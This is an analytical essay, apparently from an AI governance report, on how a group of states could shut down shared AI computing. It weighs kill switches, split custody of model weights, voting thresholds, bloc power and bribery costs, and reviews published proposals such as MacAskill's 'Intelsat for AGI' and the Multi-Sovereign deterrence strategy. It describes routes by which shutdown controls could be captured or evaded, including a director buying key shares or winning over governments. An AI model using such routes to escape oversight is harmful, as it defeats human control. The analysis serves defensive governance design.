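License checks and encrypted models would make a captured site less valuable, as the 1946 group hoped denatured material would. The captor could use the machines only until their license lapsed and, under split custody, would lose the models in any power cut. The signature check therefore limits a host that captures a site, while the physical veto lets the host stop a director who has defeated that check.

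The treaty could also try to separate the two powers. Each host could have a switch outside the fence that cut off the grid supply, the batteries and the generators together, while staff from other countries controlled the doors. The host could then stop the site without going in. The foreign staff could not keep its police out for long, but if the police forced their way in, the other states would have a fairly clear sign that the host wanted more than a shutdown.

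The 1946 plan discouraged seizure by ensuring that other countries could respond with plants of their own. If A seized its half of the AI authority's computing, the other hosts could likewise take over their sites and begin training powerful models. That would reduce what A gained from the seizure, but it would also end the limits on AI.

### Remote sites, neutral hosts, guards and shared supplies

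The states could change who is close enough to stop or capture a site, or what a captor would need to keep it running.

| Arrangement | Who could stop the site | Who could capture it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote site, such as an isolated island | whoever controls its supplies or can send a force | the staff, or a state with a strong navy | no member's police can act quickly against the director |
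| Neutral host | the host | the host, or a stronger neighbor | one small government may come under heavy pressure |
| Foreign guards in a member state | the host, if the guards let it | the host, after a confrontation with the guards | guards may obstruct a justified shutdown |
| Power and parts from other members | the host or an essential supplier | a state that can replace every missing supply | more states can stop enforcement |

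A remote site would appeal to members that feared the host more than the director, but it would be a mistake for those that mainly feared the director, since he would control the only people for hundreds of miles. Only the states with aircraft carriers could reach it, and most of the nine have none, so members would lose their equal access and gain little protection from the strongest states.

A neutral host might have little use for captured machines, but putting all the data centers in one neutral country would be unwise. That country's government could end enforcement alone, and a violator would need to threaten only that government. Several neutral hosts would be better, if the states could find several that all nine trusted.

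Foreign guards would probably be as weak against a host's army as the 1946 group expected. They would be useful because they would make a seizure visible and force the host to confront soldiers from several countries. They could also become hostages, as UN personnel did in Bosnia. Their orders would need to allow a lawful shutdown, but a guard at the gate would struggle to tell whether the police in front of him had come to carry one out.

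Making a site depend on supplies from other member states comes closest to separating the power to stop it from the power to capture it. Suppose the site in D runs on electricity from E and needs replacement parts from F, and D has no substitute for either. Any of the three could stop the site, although F's refusal would take effect only as parts wore out. If D seized the site, it would need both E and F to keep supplying it to keep the machines running.

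This works only while D really depends on E. D could quietly build a power station or fill a warehouse with spare parts, so inspectors would have to check for both. The arrangement would also let E switch off a site for reasons unrelated to the director, such as a quarrel with D over electricity prices. A second supplier would reduce that risk, but D would then need to win over only one of the two to keep a captured site running.

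## Published designs for shutdown by member states

The nine states are invented, but several writers have drafted plans that would let real governments shut down shared AI computing. No government has adopted any of these plans. Some are meant to guard against the most powerful member, others against the central body itself.

### Intelsat for AGI

In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes that a group of mostly allied democracies build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. He borrows much of the structure from Intelsat, the international consortium that ran communications satellites, and calls the project "Intelsat for AGI".

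It would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

MacAskill worries that the United States might take full control of the data centers once the project had built AGI. Half of the computing would be on American soil. He therefore wants the data centers to have kill switches that every founding member's leaders can access. He also wants the project to encrypt the models' weights and distribute parts to the founders, so that nobody can decrypt the weights unless six founders agree. He suggests Shamir's secret sharing for this, if it is technically feasible.

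The two protections work best together, as with split custody of the authority's models. After the founders cut the power, the United States would need five other founders to restart the model, unless an unencrypted copy survived.

MacAskill doesn't specify whether "access" to a kill switch lets any one founder stop every data center or requires the founders to act together. If one founder is enough, the United States cannot keep the data centers running by winning over the other seven, but New Zealand could stop the whole project over a trade dispute. After a shutdown, any four founders could keep the models from restarting by refusing to decrypt the weights.

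MacAskill thinks the United States might reject the kill switches. He offers a milder version, credited to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. He doesn't say how large the fractions would be. If they were proportional to the founders' investments, the eight smaller founders could together destroy about 22% of the chips. This would be expensive, and the United States would still have most of the chips.

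Forethought, which published the plan, describes it as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. MacAskill expects the specifics to be "almost certainly off-base" and doesn't currently plan to continue this research. He has become more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe.

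The draft treaty in his appendix omits the kill switches and the divided weights. It also requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, without the separate agreement of six founders. A small founder that signed this draft would lack most of the protection offered in the plan.

### A switch for a minority of members

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (2026) is closer to the nine-state case because it would create a powerful central body and give its members ways to stop it. Its author published it as a 16-page summary, which takes precedence over a longer report where the two differ.

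The central body, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, would gather most of the world's advanced AI computing in one or a few monitored sites. It would develop AI there and let member states use the results for approved purposes. At first its executive would resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which managed coal and steel for six countries from the 1950s. The executive could act quickly and fairly independently, but governments would check its decisions and a parliament could dismiss it.

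The organization could punish a violator by cutting off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing in general. Harsher steps would need the support of more members.

A minority of members, illustratively about 30%, could also use a remote off-switch. A large enough minority could likewise vote to pause AI progress when the organization wanted to continue. The proposal calls for a threshold low enough that a coalition cannot shield a dangerous project by declining to act, but high enough that one or a few states cannot abuse the switch.

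In a body of nine members, the 30% rule would let any three states stop the machines. To give any three states the same power through an expiring license, the treaty would have to require seven signatures for each renewal. The author also suggests that an early coalition could consist of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Under the 30% rule, any one of them could stop the machines. The author is open to a higher threshold, possibly above half, but that would make it easier for a coalition to protect a violator.

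The summary doesn't explain how the members' votes would reach the machines or who would maintain the equipment that received them. If the organization's own engineers maintained it, they could disconnect it.

The author proposes that if the organization were captured, a state with the means could, in extreme cases, attack the sites, which would be in remote places to limit harm to civilians. An attack would not require the organization's help or a vote.

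### Off-switches between rivals

The Multi-Sovereign strategy extends an idea from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which describes a standoff between rivals called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, perhaps through cyberattacks on data centers or even strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

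The Multi-Sovereign strategy from Hendrycks and his co-authors would keep important AI assets easy to disrupt, to make this standoff more stable. It might also include jointly controlled off-switches for destabilizing projects, to help states advance at a similar pace. The strategy gives no threshold and doesn't specify whether a project would run or stop if nobody acted.

A joint off-switch would be a much less dangerous way to stop a project than a missile, but it would be harder to arrange because, unlike sabotage, it would need the consent of the country that owns the data center. That country might let its rivals install a switch if it believed they would otherwise attack.

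The Multi-Sovereign strategy argues that such a standoff would probably not be enough, because states could develop AI in secret, and even states with equally capable AI would race to automate their armies and economies. It proposes a central organization partly to end that race.

### Vetoes over a central body

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), uses appointments and vetoes to restrain its central body.

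The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site inspectors representing the United States and China. Either country's inspectors could refuse, so this is a two-of-two rule for authorizing a single run.

A Coalition Technical Body would run the system under a director-general, whom an Executive Council would appoint for four years and could recall. The Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries would have no such veto, though the Council could invite some of them to its discussions.

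In an emergency the director-general could immediately change certain limits, including the size of permitted training runs. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, which would require both governments' consent. It would expire like a license, but because it is a rule, people would have to notice that it had lapsed and act on it.

Recalling the director-general might be difficult. The Council takes new decisions by consensus, and if a recall counts as one, China could keep him in office even if the United States wanted to remove him. The United States could still veto his actions.

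Scher and colleagues also try to limit what the central body could misuse. It would do only what they think a single body must do, while the United States and China checked compliance through their own parallel efforts. The nine states could likewise leave more of the enforcement to their own governments, so they would have fewer machines to switch off. But small states would depend more on what the large ones chose to tell them.

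### A leading state or the authority itself

| Design | Who holds the power | What they can stop | Threshold | If nobody acts | Mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill: kill switches | leaders of nine founders | the project's data centers | unclear; perhaps one founder | the machines run | the United States |
| MacAskill: divided weights | nine founders | decryption of stored models | six to decrypt, so four can refuse | the weights stay locked | the United States |
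| Multi-Sovereign strategy: off-switch | member states | AI computing, including the organization's | about 30% of members, as an illustration | the machines run | a violator or the organization |
| Multi-Sovereign strategy: force | any state with the means | the sites | one | the machines run | a violator or the organization |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: off-switches, as the Multi-Sovereign strategy describes them | rival states jointly | destabilizing projects | none given | not specified | a state seeking dominance |
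| Scher and colleagues: Council vetoes | the United States and China | the technical body's decisions | one | the decision stands, but an emergency change lapses after 30 days | the central body |

MacAskill's protections could restrain both the United States and a rogue manager of an international project, provided that the manager's staff couldn't disable them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that the chief executive of a private AGI company might outwit or ignore the board once the company had AGI. The head of an intergovernmental project could do the same to its board of governors.

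Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse centralized computing and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument supports having the agreement, but it doesn't show that two vetoes are enough to protect the other members. If the United States and China agreed to misuse the technical body, no one on the initial Council would object.

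### Deadlock and hostage-taking

A deadlock has different effects under each design. If MacAskill's founders couldn't agree, the project would not deploy its next model, which might be a tolerable delay. If the United States and China couldn't agree, the existing limits on training would stay in force, but they could become too loose. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If their ban on research failed to slow this trend, a limit left unchanged for three years would allow models that now take 27 times as much computing as the limit permits. A country that wanted weaker limits could then get them by vetoing every update.

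States are more likely to use a shutdown power to extract concessions when a few of them can stop something that everyone uses. Under MacAskill's design, four founding states could refuse to decrypt the weights until the others gave them a larger share of the profits. The threat would be more serious under the Multi-Sovereign strategy, because its organization would control most of the computing that runs advanced AI as well as the computing that trains it, so a minority could threaten services in every member state.

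The author argues that members would gain so much from the organization that none would have a rational reason to defect. But a state can remain a member and still threaten to use the switch.

### Persuading the leading states

The states that these designs would restrain most have the least need to join. MacAskill tries to win over the United States by offering it a majority of the votes, half of the computing, shared costs and first claim on scarce chips. These concessions make the other founders' checks more important, and would also make it easier for the United States to disable the switches on its own soil.

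He also considers threats, such as the Netherlands refusing to supply the machines that make advanced chips, or other founders starting a rival project. He admits that many such demands are "far outside the current realm of likelihood", but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. Scher and colleagues similarly write that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop AI development. They propose starting with less demanding steps and adding restrictions as political support grows.

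The Multi-Sovereign strategy would apply more pressure. France, Britain and other European states would announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, what kinds of AI development they might act to stop, and would strengthen their nuclear forces. The author calls this "coercive cooperation" and admits that heavy-handed pressure could harden opinion in the country it was meant to persuade.

### The risk of armed intervention

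Multi-Sovereign says a missile attack on a data center would come only after trade restrictions, cyberattacks and sabotage had failed. It notes that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. The comparison is not very reassuring, because Russia and Ukraine were already at war, whereas an attack on a data center could start one. The paper also describes how Russia might turn to limited nuclear strikes if conventional strikes on American AI infrastructure failed. Its author is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

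Other writers disagree about the deterrence argument behind it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the argument against critics. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) uses it as an example of the hype about military AI's effect on deterrence.

The right to use force would also undermine the voting rule. A state that had long-range missiles but failed to persuade 30% of the members could still threaten to attack the sites. The strongest states could then each force a shutdown alone, while weaker states would still need allies.

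## Choosing a threshold when states vote in blocs

A six-of-nine rule requires six signatures, but the members' protection depends on how many governments decide separately. If five of the nine states always vote together, the nine keys represent at most five separate decisions, one by the bloc and one by each of the other four states.

### Nine separate decisions, or five

Suppose that a stop order needs five of nine signatures and that every government decides independently. In this example, which uses invented percentages, each government has a 5% chance of signing when the authority has done nothing wrong, because of bad information or bad motives. That chance rises to only 80% when the authority has gone rogue, since some governments will hesitate and others may be unable to act.

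A wrongful shutdown takes at least five mistaken signatures. There are 126 ways to choose five states out of nine, so the chance that exactly five sign is 126 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁴, or about 0.000032. The chance that exactly six sign is 84 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95³, or about 0.000001, and the chance that seven or more sign adds almost nothing. The total is about 0.00003, or one in 30,000.

The same calculation with 0.8 gives the chance that a needed shutdown succeeds:

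| States that sign | Ways to choose them | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126 | 6.6% |
| 6 | 84 | 17.6% |
| 7 | 36 | 30.2% |
| 8 | 9 | 30.2% |
| 9 | 1 | 13.4% |
| At least 5 | | 98.0% |

Now suppose five of the states vote as a bloc, with the same chances of 5% and 80% for the bloc as a whole. The bloc alone decides the outcome, because it has the five signatures needed and the other four states cannot reach five without it. A wrongful shutdown now has a 5% chance, about 1,500 times as high as before, and a needed one succeeds only 80% of the time.

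A different threshold can reduce one of these errors, but not both:

| Signatures needed to stop | Wrongful shutdown, nine separate states | Wrongful shutdown, bloc of five | Needed shutdown, nine separate states | Needed shutdown, bloc of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06% | 5.0% | 99.7% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 5% | 98% | 80% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.9% | 91% | 80% |
| 7 | 0.000003% | 0.07% | 74% | 78% |

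With a threshold of four, the other states can stop the machines without the bloc, but the bloc can still stop them alone, so the risk of a wrongful shutdown stays at 5%. With a threshold of six or seven, the bloc needs partners, but the other states also need the bloc, so a needed shutdown can succeed at most 80% of the time. At seven, voting as a bloc slightly improves the odds of a needed shutdown, because the bloc supplies five of the seven signatures when it signs.

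Smaller blocs also raise the risk of error. If only three states act as one and the threshold is five, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 0.16%, about fifty times the figure for separate states, and a needed shutdown succeeds 93% of the time. Governments with no alliance could also make the same mistake together if they all relied on one false report.

### The largest bloc a threshold can tolerate

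Let n be the number of keys, m the threshold and b the number of keys in the largest bloc. The bloc should be unable to do two things:

- **Act alone.** It can do this if b is at least m, so m must be at least b + 1.
- **Block alone.** It can do this if the other n − b keys fall short of m, so m must be at most n − b.

A threshold can meet both conditions only if b + 1 is at most n − b, which means n must be at least 2b + 1. The largest bloc must therefore hold fewer than half the keys.

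Lost keys make this harder. If l states outside the bloc have lost theirs, only n − b − l keys remain to outvote it. The threshold can't be higher than that, so n must be at least 2b + l + 1. For nine keys, the possibilities are:

| Keys in the largest bloc | Thresholds that meet both conditions | Lost keys the lowest of these can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 to 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 to 6 | 2 |
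| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 or more | none | none |

The six-of-nine rule prevents a bloc of three from vetoing a decision only while all six other states can sign. If one of them loses its key, the bloc can veto decisions on its own.

The condition also applies to each bloc separately. Suppose the nine states split into two blocs of four and one unaligned state, and the threshold is five. Neither bloc can act or block alone, so this threshold meets the condition. But whenever the blocs disagree, the unaligned state decides, which gives both blocs a strong incentive to bribe or threaten it.

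### MacAskill's nine founders

Five of the nine founders in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" are English-speaking allies: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They hold a majority of the keys, so if they vote together, no threshold meets both conditions. To meet both, the project would need at least two more founders from outside the alliance, making eleven, and a threshold of six. Even then, it would have no spare keys.

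The allies might not always vote together. According to Forethought, MacAskill chose them because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. They would often be judging the same intelligence, though they wouldn't have to agree. He also suggests that the other democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington, to check American power better. If that coalition held, four of the five allies would be voting against the United States. The founders would have to guess whether those four would side with the United States or the coalition in a crisis.

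Banzhaf power measures how much influence each voter has under a given voting rule. Lionel Penrose devised the measure in 1946, and John Banzhaf reintroduced it in 1965, according to Moravian University's *Calculating Power*. A voter is decisive in a group that can carry a decision if the group would fail without that voter. A voter's power is the number of groups in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of these numbers for all voters.

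With a threshold of six and the five allies voting as one, the calculation is short:

1. A winning group must contain the bloc, because the other four states have only four keys.
2. The bloc also needs at least one of the four others. There are 15 ways to choose one or more of them, so there are 15 winning groups.
3. The bloc is decisive in all 15.
4. Japan is decisive in only one, the group made up of the bloc and Japan. The same goes for the Netherlands, South Korea and Germany.

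That makes 19 decisive votes. The bloc has 15/19 of the power, or 79%, and each of the other four has 1/19, or about 5%. If all nine voted separately, each would have 1/9, and the five allies would together have 56%.

As *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* explains, the Shapley–Shubik index instead counts the orders of support in which each voter is pivotal. Here it gives almost the same answer, 80% for the bloc and 5% for each other state.

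Both figures are calculated as if every combination of voters were possible, whatever the states want. They also don't distinguish the power to start an action from the power to prevent one. If a stop order needs six signatures, the bloc can prevent a stop but needs a partner to order one. If renewing a license needs six, the bloc alone can stop the machines by refusing to sign, and so can the other four states if they all refuse. The bloc's Banzhaf power is 15/19 in both cases.

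### The costs of being outvoted and of reaching agreement

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how a rational person would choose a voting rule. In their account, requiring more people to agree reduces the harm he expects from decisions that others make against his interests, down to zero under unanimity, because he can then block anything that would hurt him. It also increases the time and effort needed to reach agreement. The best rule minimizes the sum of the expected harm and this effort.

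Bargaining gets much harder as the threshold nears unanimity. If a decision needs five of nine votes and one voter demands too much, the others can seek another voter's support instead. If it needs all nine, each voter can hold out for most of the gains, and the most stubborn voters get the largest share.

Buchanan and Tullock treat a simple majority as just one of many possible thresholds, and argue that a group should use different rules for different decisions. Where a decision could take away someone's property, people will accept the slow bargaining that a high threshold requires in exchange for protection. For routine public services, they will prefer a lower threshold.

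For the nine states, this supports a high threshold for destroying the authority's models and a lower one for a brief pause. But unanimity protects a state only if doing nothing is safe. If a license lapses unless all nine states renew it, any one of them can impose a shutdown on the other eight. In that case, requiring more signatures to renew the license exposes each state to more harm from the others.

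The theory also assumes that people don't know whether they will be in the majority on future issues, so they choose a rule that would be fair from either side. Buchanan and Tullock say their analysis has little relevance where permanent coalitions are predictable and one of them already has a clear advantage. The founders of an AI authority would be close to that case, since they would know who was allied with whom. Buchanan and Tullock add that the problem is smaller if membership in coalitions shifts. Two allies might, for example, disagree about chip exports but agree about inspections.

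### Why major states would demand vetoes

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect major states to reject any voting rule that lets others outvote them. Their argument concerns the rules programmed into AI chips, but it also applies to a joint off-switch. A majority could write a rule that looked neutral but slowed down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, either because of a political quarrel or to force the leading AI state to share its technology. No known mechanism can guarantee that the rules will be neutral, so a major state would probably insist on having enough votes to block any rule.

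Under a k-of-n rule, blocking a decision takes n − k + 1 votes, one more than Aarne and Petrie's figure of n − k. Splitting a major state's votes among several representatives would not help much because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, the state's government would have a reason to make all of the representatives vote the same way.

They do see an argument for letting a supermajority overrule any one state, since this might be the best defense against a state that is gaining too much power. Governments might accept such a rule if they were unsure which of them would be overruled, but the state that currently leads in AI has less reason to be unsure.

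Vetoes greatly affect the error rates. With the earlier percentages, if three major states each have a veto over a stop order, a needed shutdown succeeds at most 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time, even if the other six states all vote for it. If the three instead have a veto over renewing the license, any one of them can stop the machines. A needed shutdown then succeeds at least 99% of the time, but the chance of a wrongful one is at least 14% (1 − 0.95³).

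Vetoes over new rules create a different problem. Aarne and Petrie note that the veto holder most willing to take risks would determine how strict the rules could be, because no restriction could pass without its consent. The more states hold vetoes, the more risk the most risk-tolerant of them is likely to accept. They suggest that small states could share one veto as a group, which would give them a reason to join without adding many more vetoes.

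The United States alone can veto major policy decisions at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). These decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has 16.49%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), which leaves all the other members together with 83.51%. Members' votes depend mainly on their financial contributions. Most day-to-day decisions, such as approving loans to individual countries, need only 50%.

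In 2023 the IMF's governors approved an increase in members' basic contributions. The increase could not take effect without the United States, which needed an act of Congress to take part. By December 2025 Congress had not passed one, although both the Biden and Trump administrations had asked for it in their budgets. A state can therefore block a decision that its executive supports. The nine states would face this risk if any of them required its legislature's consent before using its key.

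### Giving the bloc fewer shares

One remedy is to give the bloc's members less weight. Suppose the five English-speaking allies get one share each, the other four founders get two each, and a stop order takes eight of the thirteen shares. With five shares, the allies would need two of the other founders to join them. The other four founders have eight shares together, so they can issue the order without the allies.

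| | Six of nine equal keys | Eight of thirteen weighted shares |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrongful shutdown | 0.9% | 0.07% |
| Chance that a needed shutdown succeeds | 80% | 86% |
| Bloc's Banzhaf power | 79% (15/19) | 38% (10/26) |
| Each other founder's Banzhaf power | 5% (1/19) | 15% (4/26) |

This assumes that the four other founders still decide separately. If one of them lost its shares, the allies could block a stop again. If the threshold were lowered to six, any three of the four could act without the allies, but the allies would need only one partner to act.

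This allocation works well mathematically but would probably fail politically, because the United States would have half as many shares as the Netherlands. International organizations more often give the most votes to the members that pay the most, as the IMF does.

The original Intelsat also based votes on members' financial stakes, but its 1964 agreement (reproduced in the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library) required certain important decisions to have the support of members whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's by at least 12.5. The largest member could therefore never make these decisions alone, even if its share grew.

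Under the Intelsat rule, a decision needs at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member has, so a large enough member could still block the others. If votes add up to 100 and the largest member has v, the others can act without it only if 100 − v is at least v + 12.5, which means v must be at most 43.75. MacAskill would give the United States 52 votes. A decision would then need 64.5, and the other members would have only 48.

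Weights are also hard to change later. In their study of voting reform at the World Bank, Vestergaard and Wade explain that any shareholder can veto a capital increase that would dilute its relative voting share. They describe how American, European and Japanese resistance repeatedly defeated proposals for a fairer distribution of votes. The nine states should expect similar resistance if they start with unequal shares and plan to correct them afterwards.

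### Requiring consent from each bloc

The founders could keep one key each and require signatures from both groups, but requiring just one from each would add nothing to a plain six-of-nine rule. Any six signers already include at least one from outside the alliance and at least two from inside it.

Adding that requirement to a threshold of five would make more difference. The five allies could act alone under a plain five-of-nine rule, but not with the requirement added. The four other founders would need only one ally to join them, instead of the two needed under the six-of-nine rule. If each ally had an independent 20% chance of joining them in a clear case, at least one would do so 67% of the time, but at least two only 26% of the time.

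If the alliance's members voted together, they could still block any stop order. A consent rule gives every united group a veto, so it protects better against misuse than against a failure to act.

The treaty would also have to name the groups, and governments might resent being labeled as someone else's follower. Alliances can also change after the treaty is signed. If Japan later joined the English-speaking bloc, its signature would still count as consent from outside the bloc, and the six states could stop the machines on their own.

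IMF rules combine two counts in a similar way. An amendment to the IMF's charter takes effect only if three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes, accept it, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. Small countries can block an amendment if more than two-fifths of the members withhold acceptance, and the United States can block one alone because it holds more than 15% of the votes. Requiring both counts makes the power to amend harder to abuse, but also harder to use.

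### Separate thresholds for a pause and a permanent shutdown

The states could make a short pause easy to order and permanent disablement hard. For example, any four of nine could pause the machines, but disabling them permanently would take seven. With a bloc of five and the earlier percentages, a needed pause would succeed 88% of the time and a wrongful one 5% of the time. For permanent disablement, the figures would be 78% and 0.07%. The states would accept more mistaken pauses because they could reverse them.

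Two arms control treaties set different thresholds for starting and stopping an inspection. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* provides for an Executive Council of 51 members, which would vote as follows:

| Decision | Votes | If too few members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Start an inspection | 30 in favor | no inspection |
| Stop it after the first progress report | 26 against continuing | the inspection continues |
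| Extend it beyond 60 days | 26 in favor | no extension |
| Reject the inspectors' advice to end it | 34 against ending | the inspection ends |

Twenty-two members can prevent an inspection from starting by withholding their votes, but they can't stop one that is already under way. No region has more than ten seats on the council, so two regions voting as a bloc could not prevent an inspection.

In March 2024, the head of the treaty's organization told the UN Security Council that the treaty was still not in force (*Statement From CTBTO Executive Secretary Dr Robert Floyd*, 2024). These inspection rules had therefore not been tested in a real dispute.

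Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, an inspection that one state requests of another goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote against it within 12 hours, so a violator would need a very large bloc to stop it.

Under both treaties, the state that requests an inspection and the state it accuses can't vote on it. The nine states could adopt this rule for a stop order that would shield a member under investigation. The rule would prevent a major state from using its veto to protect itself, although its allies could still vote on its behalf. Major states would also lose part of what Aarne and Petrie expect them to demand.

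### Letting a pause expire

A low threshold for pausing is dangerous if restarting takes many signatures. If any four states could pause the machines but restarting them took six, the same four could keep them off forever by refusing to sign. A pause should therefore end automatically, perhaps after 14 days, unless seven states vote to make it permanent.

The four states could still order a new pause every time the old one ended. To limit this, the treaty could require six signatures for a second pause within three months. Under *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, a state that makes a frivolous or abusive inspection request can temporarily lose its right to request inspections. The nine states could similarly suspend a member's right to sign pause orders to penalize abuse, if the machines could identify the signers.

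The rule for renewing the license also has to be compatible with the time limit on pauses. If renewal takes six signatures, any four states can stop the machines by refusing to sign, so limiting pauses to 14 days gives little protection against blackmail. The states could let any three members renew the license. Stopping the machines permanently would then take seven refusals, the same as the number of votes needed to disable them.

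This combination would make blackmail harder, but it would also help a rogue director with three loyal governments. Four other states could pause his machines for two weeks, but his three supporters could stop them from disabling the machines permanently and could renew his license. The states could reduce this danger by having the machines restart in a restricted mode that only renews companies' chip licenses. Lifting the restriction could require six signatures, so that three loyal governments could keep the authority running but could not restore the director's full powers.

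## Collusion, pressure and hidden dependence among key holders

The alliance among MacAskill's English-speaking founders is public, so the others can allow for it when they choose a threshold. They can't allow for a secret bargain or a private threat. In the nine-state case, the governments' decisions could be less independent than they look in several ways:

- Six governments conspire to use the authority against the other three, for example by cutting off their chips.
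- Someone bribes or threatens governments that would otherwise have refused.
- One party secretly controls several keys, perhaps through a shared supplier. The governments that officially hold those keys may not know.
- The director wins over so many governments that the rest can no longer switch off his machines.

The director can collude with governments most easily if stopping the machines requires a signed order, because a government that has promised him not to sign looks the same as one that sees no reason to act.

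### The cheapest coalition

An attacker can ignore the governments that are hardest to win over. Suppose each state would do what the attacker wants for a certain price, in billions of dollars. These prices are hypothetical, and they could also represent the size of the threat needed.

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

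To obtain a joint signature, the attacker pays the m lowest prices. To block one, he pays the n − m + 1 lowest.

| Signatures needed | Cost of obtaining them | Cost of blocking them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 19 |
| 6 | 31 | 11 |
| 7 | 51 | 6 |
| 8 | 81 | 3 |

Under a six-of-nine rule, a director who needs a license must spend 31 to win over six key holders, while one who only has to prevent a stop order must spend 11 to win over four. A violator who wants to halt enforcement must spend 11 if the director needs a license, or 31 if enforcement continues until a stop order is issued.

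If A became incorruptible, none of the figures in the second table would change. Raising the price of the cheapest states helps much more. If F, G, H and I each demanded 8, obtaining six signatures would cost 52 and blocking them would cost 32.

An attacker also doesn't have to pay governments that already agree with him. If B, C and D would renew the director's license anyway, he needs only G, H and I, for a total of 6.

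The director would gain more from buying a state's share of the key than from buying its signature. With a three-month license, he would have to buy six signatures four times a year. If six states sold him copies of their shares, he would pay once and could sign for himself until the states changed the key.

### Small states and the director's favors

When all states hold equal keys, each key is worth the same to a buyer, but a billion dollars matters far more to a small government than to a large one. Small states are therefore attractive targets, even though the states may have chosen equal keys to protect the smaller ones.

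The director can also offer favors that take him almost no effort. He could approve licenses for I's banks within an hour, or let I's hospitals use the authority's best models. He could also delay I's applications. He would not need to mention the next renewal, because I's ministers would see the connection. A could retaliate by cutting the power to the data center it hosts, but I hosts none and has nowhere else to get licenses. A large member whose companies supply I's AI services would have similar leverage.

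The states could weaken this leverage by guaranteeing each member a minimum supply of licenses that the director cannot delay, much like the baseline ruleset that Aarne and Petrie propose for chips. That would do more for I's independence than a second key, whose use the director could influence in the same way.

### Five approvals from one break-in

In March 2022 thieves stole two digital currencies from the Ronin bridge, which moved digital money between two networks. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a currency tied to the dollar. Nine computers called validators checked withdrawals, and five of them had to sign each one.

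Sky Mavis, the company behind the network, controlled four of the nine validators, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*. A separate organization, Axie DAO, ran another. In November 2021, Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign certain transactions on its behalf to help with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. An intruder who tricked a Sky Mavis employee could therefore obtain all five signatures through one company's systems.

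The company noticed the theft six days later, after a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that the company had chosen a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight, which made forgery harder but let any two validators block every withdrawal.

Sky Mavis named the small number of validators as the root cause and planned to increase it to 21, and eventually to more than 100. But more validators help only if separate organizations run them. If Sky Mavis had run a hundred validators on the same systems, one break-in might still have exposed enough keys.

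The nine states could slip into a similar arrangement. H might be short of specialists and let A's technicians operate its signing device during an emergency, then forget to revoke their access. Any permission to sign for another state should expire automatically, and inspectors should check who actually operates each device.

The states might also buy all their devices from one manufacturer, which could hide a flaw in every device. For AI chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two security processors made by rival blocs, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Countries outside both blocs could trust the chip as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude. A signing device could use the same arrangement, though everyone would still have to trust the casing around the mechanism that compares the outputs.

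### Signatures that identify their signers

FROST signatures don't reveal who signed. Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* that asking the signers to include their names in the message would not solve this, because they could name someone else. They describe accountable threshold signatures, which reveal who signed and prevent one group from framing another.

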